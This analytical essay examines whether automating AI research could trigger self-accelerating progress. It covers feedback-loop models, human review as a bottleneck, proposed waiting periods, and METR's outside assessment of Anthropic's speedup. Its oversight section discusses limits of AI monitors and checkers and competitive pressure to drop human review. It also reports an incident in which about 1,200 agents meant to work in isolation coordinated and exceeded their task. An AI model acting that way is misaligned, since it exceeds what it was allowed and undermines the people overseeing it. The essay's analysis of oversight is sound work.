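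The human share is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person takes. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli then estimates how much work lies in tasks of each length, based on how long people needed for 96 of METR's test tasks. On this estimate, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do.

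Some of that progress came from more training compute, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software. Software progress alone would remove about 69% of the remaining human work each year. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45, far above the threshold.

Even in Amdahl's case, where σ is zero, Tadepalli's formula gives capability returns of 1.35, which is still high enough for acceleration. So if the human share of research has been shrinking this fast, and continues to, indispensable human tasks would not prevent acceleration before full automation. Of the available estimates, this is the most direct evidence against treating 100% automation as the threshold.

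The time-horizon evidence assumes that longer tasks are harder, so a model that can do eight-hour tasks can also do every shorter one. But deciding which of two promising projects to drop may take a research director ten minutes, and AI might learn to do it well only after it can do a month of programming. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with results that are fairly easy to check. If research depends on short, difficult judgements, the human share of the work will stop shrinking long before the time-horizon trend implies.

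Efficiency is the more immediate constraint in the model. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Capability returns exceeded 1 in 85% of them, efficiency returns in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it reflects the chosen ranges and some of the data are poor. Estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from about 9% to more than threefold. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

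The ratio is so close to 1 that small choices in measurement can also change the conclusion. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff alone, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power and put the growth of effort at threefold a year. With that figure, efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.84, and progress would not keep accelerating.

In Tadepalli's model, AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient at that task, so the model cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. People also always keep some tasks in the model, so it cannot show what would happen after the last one is automated. It does show that a laboratory could keep accelerating indefinitely with people still working there. A government using this model would watch how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run more closely than whether anybody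 still works in the laboratory. Tadepalli calculates that lowering efficiency returns by about 6% from the central estimate would rule out an explosion.

### Measuring the feedback directly

Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's prediction that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Even with no humans left in the process, diminishing returns or a shortage of chips or data could keep the feedback too weak to cause one. Their argument therefore doesn't require an estimate of the human share.

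They describe the feedback as a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop, after an adjustment for how much harder ideas become to find. Progress accelerates by itself if

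(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The return to research has the same role as r. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and they assume research effort has too. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places AI models on one scale even if the models were evaluated on different tests. Past data suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

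With a return of 1, research effort has to double for efficiency to double again in the same time. The extra 4.5 points of capability must therefore double research effort, which is roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly, so the estimate uses models further apart. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required about a tenfold gain.

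The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineers do not speed up the parts of research that depend on computing power. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that range would mean a gain of only 2% to 4% per point.

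But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It is weak evidence that acceleration had not become self-sustaining by September 2026, and is of little use for predicting the following year.

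This condition does not include the share of tasks that people do, so removing people matters only if it strengthens one of the links, most likely the response of research effort to capability. In a laboratory where all work waits for human decisions, a more capable model adds almost nothing to research effort, and the loop is very weak. Removing people could then raise the loop's strength from far below 1 to above 1, which would be a difference in kind. If the work waits for chips instead, removing people would change very little.

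Forecasters also treat automation and acceleration as separate events. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median probability of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Clark may be more optimistic about AI, but someone could consistently think that this automation is likely and that a threefold acceleration is unlikely.

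### Acceleration that stops again

A loop that is strong enough today may weaken later, producing the kind of temporary growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues warn of. If AI can improve only one of two equally costly processes, a 1% improvement in that process at first makes training as a whole 0.5% more efficient. Once AI has made the process ten times as efficient, another 1% improvement adds only 0.09%. The loop is then less than a fifth as strong, even though AI is still as good at research as before.

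If AI can improve only the processes that use 90% of the computation, Amdahl's law limits the overall efficiency gain to at most tenfold. A tenfold gain in a few months would still alarm a rival government, and at first it would look the same as the start of a longer acceleration.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold in terms borrowed from epidemics. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other. Similarly, AI progress amplifies itself if each small improvement leads to more than one equally useful improvement in the next round of development. Burtsev's reproduction number is

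R = (potential gain in research productivity × share of it that reaches the next system) / (rate at which research becomes harder)

R can pass 1 while people remain in the process. If they check and adopt AI's contributions efficiently, most of the potential gain reaches the next system. A laboratory without people could have a lower R than one with people if much of its AI's work failed testing. Burtsev therefore places the difference in kind at R = 1, which a laboratory might reach before full automation, after it, or never.

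Such a threshold would be hard to see. When R is just above 1, improvements build on one another so slowly that progress looks ordinary. The time between generations also limits how fast these gains build up. If R is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next system, its effect takes almost two years to double, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime. Conversely, a company can progress very quickly with R below 1 if it buys enough chips. R can fall below 1 again as research becomes harder.

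Laboratories that learn from one another could cross the threshold together even if none has crossed it alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 equally useful improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain acceleration by itself, but together they could, because each improvement leads to 1.1 others across the two. Burtsev's scenarios are demonstrations rather than forecasts, and nobody has measured R in a real laboratory.

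### What the last human task changes

The models disagree about the last human task because they make different assumptions about the tasks that remain.

| Assumption | When acceleration can start | What changes when the last human task goes |
|---|---|---|
| People keep a fixed share, and no task can replace another | For a while before full automation, but lastingly only after it | Acceleration can last, if r is above 1 |
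| People keep a fixed share, but AI labour can partly replace theirs (Cobb–Douglas) | When AI's share passes 1/r | Acceleration becomes somewhat stronger |
| AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year (Aghion and colleagues) | Not during this process, which gives faster but steady growth | Steady progress can become accelerating progress, if r is above 1 |
| The human share shrinks fast enough as AI improves (Tadepalli) | While people still have tasks, if efficiency also grows fast enough | Progress was already accelerating |
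| Only the strength of the feedback matters (Cunningham and colleagues, Burtsev) | When the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research | Acceleration starts only if people were what kept the feedback weak |

A laboratory that was already accelerating could still jump in speed when its last human tasks are automated. The size of the jump depends on how much those tasks were limiting the use of AI labour. Suppose AI supplies 5,000 times as much labour as the human staff, roughly the ratio of 20 million AI researchers to 4,000 people. If people still do 1% of the tasks and extra work on other tasks cannot make up for them, automating that 1% multiplies research effort by 50. If extra work can partly make up for them, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, automating them adds only 17%.

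## How human review becomes the slowest step, and the choice to keep or drop it

Even if AI can do every research task, a company can still require people to approve the results before anyone builds on them. How long it keeps that rule depends on how much approval slows it down and on whether its competitors accept the same delay.

Review is already a constraint. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality, but reviewers still have to read all the code. An engineer who once spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need a full working day to read eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing it and review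 it instead.

Models and their safeguards need checking as well as code. According to the UK AI Security Institute's November 2026 *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI, faster research could outpace the work of measuring what models can do, assessing their risks and testing safeguards.

### What a check costs

Suppose the last five hours of human work in the 100-hour project are review, so automating the rest can make the project at most 20 times faster. Before automation, dropping the review would have made the project about 5% faster. Once AI does everything else 100 times faster than people, the project takes 5.95 hours, and review still takes five of them. Dropping the review would then cut the project to 57 minutes, so a competitor that skipped it would be more than six times as fast.

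Human review slows a project less when another step is also slow. If the project also needs ten hours of computation that AI cannot speed up, dropping five hours of review makes it only about 1.5 times faster. If reviewers could work while the computation ran, dropping review would save no time. A shortage of chips therefore reduces how much oversight slows research, as well as making an intelligence explosion less likely.

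Reviewers also limit how many results a laboratory can use. If 1,000 reviewers each check ten results a day, they can check at most 10,000 a day, however many AI researchers there are. If each AI researcher produces one result a day, the first 10,000 keep the reviewers fully occupied, and another 10,000 only lengthen the queue. After 30 days, 300,000 results are waiting, and a new one will wait another 30 days for review.

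Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's computing power could sustain an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. If a company ran 20 million AI researchers and each produced one result a day, the reviewers would need about five and a half years to check a single day's output. Keeping up would take two million reviewers, far more than the number of people who now do AI software research worldwide. Hiring would help with the volume more than with the delay, because ten people cannot read one result in a tenth of the time one person needs.

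### Why competitors might drop the check

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could lose control of AI without anybody deciding to give it up. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that allow it. Managers hand tasks to AI one at a time, and each handover looks sensible because it saves time or money. Once AI sets the pace, people need even more AI to keep up. Armed forces face the same pressure, because an army without AI would lose to one that had it. Eventually people lack the skills to make the decisions themselves, and switching the systems off would cost too much.

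That account concerns whole economies and armies, but the reasoning also applies to a laboratory. In the example above, a rival without review would move six times as fast as a state that kept its five hours of review. Officials who valued the review might still drop it if they thought losing the race was worse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. A state that accepted a 10% risk of losing control of AI would be accepting a risk more than 30,000 times as high.

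Even a state in a race would have selfish reasons to keep some review. An unnoticed bug can ruin a months-long training run, so checking for it may save more time than it takes. Competition puts more pressure on checks that mainly benefit others, such as testing whether people could still control a new model, because a laboratory that skips them gets all of the added speed but shares the risk with the rest of the world.

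The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could change this calculation, because a state could use it to demand inspections of a rival's AI projects. A government that feared sabotage would have a reason to keep people in charge of its research and to let other states verify this. This works only if inspectors can tell whether people are really overseeing the research or only appear to be.

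### Four ways to use scarce reviewers

A laboratory with more results than its people can read has four main options.

| What the laboratory does | Effect on speed | What people still understand |
|---|---|---|
| People check every result | Research goes no faster than the reviewers | Most of the work, if they have enough time for each result |
| People check random samples | Little, if work continues in the meantime | How good the work is on average, but little about rare faults |
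| AI systems check everything and flag problems for people | Little, if there are few flags | Whatever the AI checkers find suspicious |
| People approve only major steps | A fixed delay at each step | The general direction, mostly from summaries |

Sampling finds common faults easily but can miss rare ones for a long time. If 1,000 reviewers check 10,000 of a day's 20 million results, they see one in 2,000. A fault that affects one result in a thousand will turn up about ten times in the first day's sample. But a fault that affects only two results a day will turn up about once in a thousand days, even if the reviewers always recognise it. That may be too late if one of those results has changed how the company trains its next model. Reviewers can improve their chances by sampling the most consequential results more heavily, if they know which ones those are.

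AI checkers can read everything, and Anthropic uses one to review each proposed change to its code before it is merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. Engineers had presumably looked at most of that code already, so the figure shows what an AI reviewer can add to human review, not how well it would do alone.

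People would still have to review whatever the AI checkers flagged. If the checkers flagged one result in 1,000, 20 million results a day would produce 20,000 flags, twice what the 1,000 reviewers can handle. Flagging fewer results would shorten the queue but let more faults through.

The larger difficulty is trusting the checkers. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as unsolved and say that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. If the checkers and the researchers are copies of one model, they may miss the same faults, and adding more checkers won't help much. A company also can't rely on instructions to keep its agents separate. Chan and colleagues recount an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another and went beyond their task. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring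 says that monitors can call in automated safeguards or a human reviewer, but that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

The delay is most predictable if humans approve only major steps. If a committee takes two weeks to approve each new model and a training run takes three months, the cycle becomes about 15% longer, whether the company has a thousand AI researchers or 20 million. However, the committee would have to judge the work of millions of AI researchers from a summary, which AI systems would probably have written.

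A laboratory can combine these methods. AI systems could check every result while people checked a sample of the ones that passed, which would show how often the AI checkers were wrong. A committee could then use that error rate when deciding whether to start the next training run. This would be much faster than having people check everything, but people would know the research mainly through statistics.

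### When approval becomes a formality

Reviewers can always keep up by spending less time on each result. A person who checks ten results in an eight-hour day can spend 48 minutes on each. At 100 results a day that falls to less than five minutes, and at 1,000 a day to 29 seconds. With 1,000 reviewers at that rate, a laboratory could truthfully report that a person had approved each of a million results a day, even though its research would run almost as if it were fully automated.

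Approval matters only if the reviewer might refuse it and the work would then stop. The reviewer therefore needs enough time and expertise to find a problem, some evidence besides the AI system's own account, and the authority to hold up an expensive project. It is hard to judge reviewers by a high approval rate, because people who approve 99.9% of results may be inattentive or may be looking at excellent work. To find out which, a company could insert known faults and count how many the reviewers catch.

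Expertise may be the hardest of these to keep. Anthropic quotes an employee to whom everything seems automated on good days, but who realises on days when everything breaks that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That was in 2026, when people still directed the research. Reviewers who had never done such research would presumably find it even harder to see what had gone wrong.

### A waiting period as a slow step added on purpose

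Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed five principles for US legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models, and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The other two are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and government power over the pace of frontier AI.

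Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. It ranges from having AI write code that filters data, which companies have done for years, to AI systems building their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. To draw a line somewhere in between, he suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

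A 60-day wait would allow at most about six such generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four, even if all other work took no time. If each generation also needed a three-month training run before the wait, the limit would be about two a year in either case.

The 60-day wait would slow research a little at today's pace and a great deal during an intelligence explosion, when generations would be much shorter. If a generation takes six months, the wait makes it eight, and a company completes a quarter fewer generations. If a generation takes two weeks, the wait makes it more than five times as long. But the rule would limit only how often a new model could join the research, not how much better each model was. With six generations a year, software could still improve at ten times today's pace if each generation made it about 23 times as efficient.

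The company could keep using its older models during the wait, so research would not stop as it would in a queue for human approval. People would have time to test the new model before its work shaped the next one. How much they learned would depend on how they used that time. In 60 days, the 1,000 reviewers in the earlier example could check 600,000 results.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. That would still allow up to 26 generations a year. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure its models against theft and improve alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very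 substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Is the wait long enough?

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians of wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
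|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer wait is generous because it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably gain less. Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Research on better methods continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

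Lifland likes the idea of waiting periods but thinks 60 to 90 days is too short. In Lifland's view, making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build such AI safely, and Lifland does not believe a year or two will be enough.

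*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is harsher, comparing the 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Even these totals overstate the delay, because research continues during each wait.

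In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of imposing a fixed wait. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Such a rule could hold back a dangerous model for as long as necessary, whereas a 60-day wait ends regardless of what the tests have found. But somebody would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and Lifland expects such judgements to be contested while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A waiting period leaves less to argue about, though an agency would still have to decide which models are significantly more capable.

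### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics doubt the motives of a company that asks for restraint while competing at the frontier. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that an earlier Anthropic proposal was not a genuine call to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this. Amodei answers that companies copy good safety practices from one another, especially from a leader. Competitive pressure is also a reason to require a wait by law, since a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, though a US law would not bind laboratories in China.

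David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the big companies that ask for them. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks described the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but said they would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the related objection that a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 calculations is about a hundredth of the computing associated with leading models, so it could impose costs on smaller developers too. Safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially if anybody can download and modify them.

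*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Amodei and Mowshowitz want both. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works mainly through claims made after the harm is done. It is a weak safeguard against losing control of an AI system, because the damage might be more than any company could pay for.

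The charge of regulatory capture fits audits and risk assessments better than it fits the waiting period. Paperwork burdens small companies most, whereas a wait hurts the company with the best new model most and doesn't affect one that only adapts small models for businesses. The wait's effect on competition would depend on how a law defined "significantly greater capabilities". If the wait applied only to models significantly better than any already in use, companies that were catching up would not have to wait, and the leader's advantage would shrink. If it applied to any model significantly better than the same company's previous one, companies that were catching up would have to wait as long as the leader, which would make catching up harder.

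## How to measure how far a laboratory has automated its research

Anyone who wants to regulate, inspect or threaten an automated laboratory first needs to know how much of its research AI already does. Companies publish several figures on this, but most of them measure something easy to count, such as lines of code, and are poor measures of how much the research still depends on people.

### Code and finished tasks

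The best-known measure is the share of code that AI writes. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% of it in May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more because they also count scripts and experimental code. Coding is only part of research, so neither figure measures how much faster research goes, and a company could reach 99% while people still chose every experiment. The share is also close to its maximum, so it will soon stop reflecting further progress.

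The amount of code has no maximum, but it can overstate how much more research is being done. If research needed code and other work in a fixed ratio, the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic would mean eight times as much research, which is twice what the company's staff estimated in March 2026. Much of the extra code probably does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, but no company would have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not save Anthropic four years of work.

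Counting the tasks that AI finishes without help is more informative. Anthropic considers a coding session successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days.

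A rate of 76% still leaves plenty for people to do. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and the failures are independent, Claude would complete all ten without correction only about 6% of the time. Another Claude model does the judging. Engineers also choose what to hand over, so the rate covers only work they thought worth delegating. The rate could fall as AI improves if they gave it harder problems.

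### What staff say about their own productivity

Asking researchers how much AI helps them has the advantage of covering the whole job. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Technical workers in METR's survey put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

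The wording of the question could explain part of this gap. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take. That is a tenfold gain in speed, but if only two of the charts were worth having, the gain in value is at most twofold. People also cannot easily tell how long a task would have taken without AI, particularly if they have not worked without it for a year.

The figures have kept rising. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that the company's internal models produce a gain of about 12 times. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

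METR has warned against relying on such surveys. In May 2026, it criticised a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the staff survey behind part of the argument provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

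METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Outsiders could not have checked much of the report's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished material, including its internal test suites and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

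### What AI can do in tests

Tests avoid the problem of people misjudging their own work. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and it may take far less than 27 hours to finish the ones it completes.

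The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because their times would make those tasks look easier than they are.

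The choice of tasks matters more than their length in judging how close research is to full automation. Most of METR's tasks have results that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work to six leading models, including the two that lead the institute's own capability index. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

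Anthropic's internal tests show the same gap between carrying out research and directing it. The company asks each model it releases to make the training code for a small AI system run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speedup of real training, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

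To test models' judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, decided whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. It preferred the step proposed by the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the step proposed by Mythos Preview in April 2026 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A model with this record would be valuable as a second opinion, but a laboratory that let it make every decision would lose many of its researchers' good choices while correcting some of their mistakes.

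None of these tests measures how much faster people work with the model. An experiment can measure that by randomly assigning people different tools. Comparing work with AI to work without it has become difficult, because developers who expect a lot of help from AI tend to avoid tasks on which they aren't allowed to use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two models instead. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a script that further trains an existing model, some using Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

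That figure covers one well-defined task and measures only the improvement from one model to another. The method could still be useful if METR repeated it with each new model. Two successive gains of 1.8 times would multiply to about 3.2 times over the oldest model, and METR could calculate this without anyone having to work without AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A laboratory that automates more of its research should eventually improve its models faster, so the pace of improvement is the most direct evidence of automation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt by outsiders to measure that pace. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as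 Fast* (2026) lists what they examined, including benchmark results, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. The METR staff also held about fifteen interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate draws on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

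Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes further progress hard to measure.

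Much of the acceleration would have been hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone are consistent with a steady pace apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. Including Anthropic's unreleased models rules out that reading. The most recent one raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. A rival government that followed only released products could therefore miss an acceleration for months.

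METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a different cause on LessWrong, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025 but not in 2024, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI had earlier found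 an acceleration in three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works best.

The parallel with OpenAI casts serious doubt on the 80% figure, because it shows that a company's progress can double without AI doing much of the research. METR may have good evidence against this explanation, but Anthropic has withheld METR's reasons for crediting AI. A useful test would be whether progress also accelerates further at other companies whose researchers rely on similar tools, as it should if AI assistance is the main cause.

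Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check one of METR's most important conclusions, that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

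The assessment was also less independent than an audit with legal powers would be. METR took no payment from Anthropic. Donations fund its work, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

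Outside access revealed that Anthropic's estimate of its speedup from AI was closer to a factor of two than its public statements had made clear. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic uses a factor of two as a warning sign in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold. With a confidence interval from 1.5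 to 2.8, no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

Despite the faster pace, Anthropic is not close to doing without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the cause of the speedup, AI nearly doubled the pace of progress while people were still indispensable. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility.

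### Working backwards from the overall speedup

Amdahl's law also works in reverse. If research as a whole has become S times as fast, and AI makes its part of the work s times as fast, then the share of the original work that AI has accelerated is

p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s)

The share p is smallest when AI does its part instantly, which makes the denominator 1. So p is at least 1 − 1/S.

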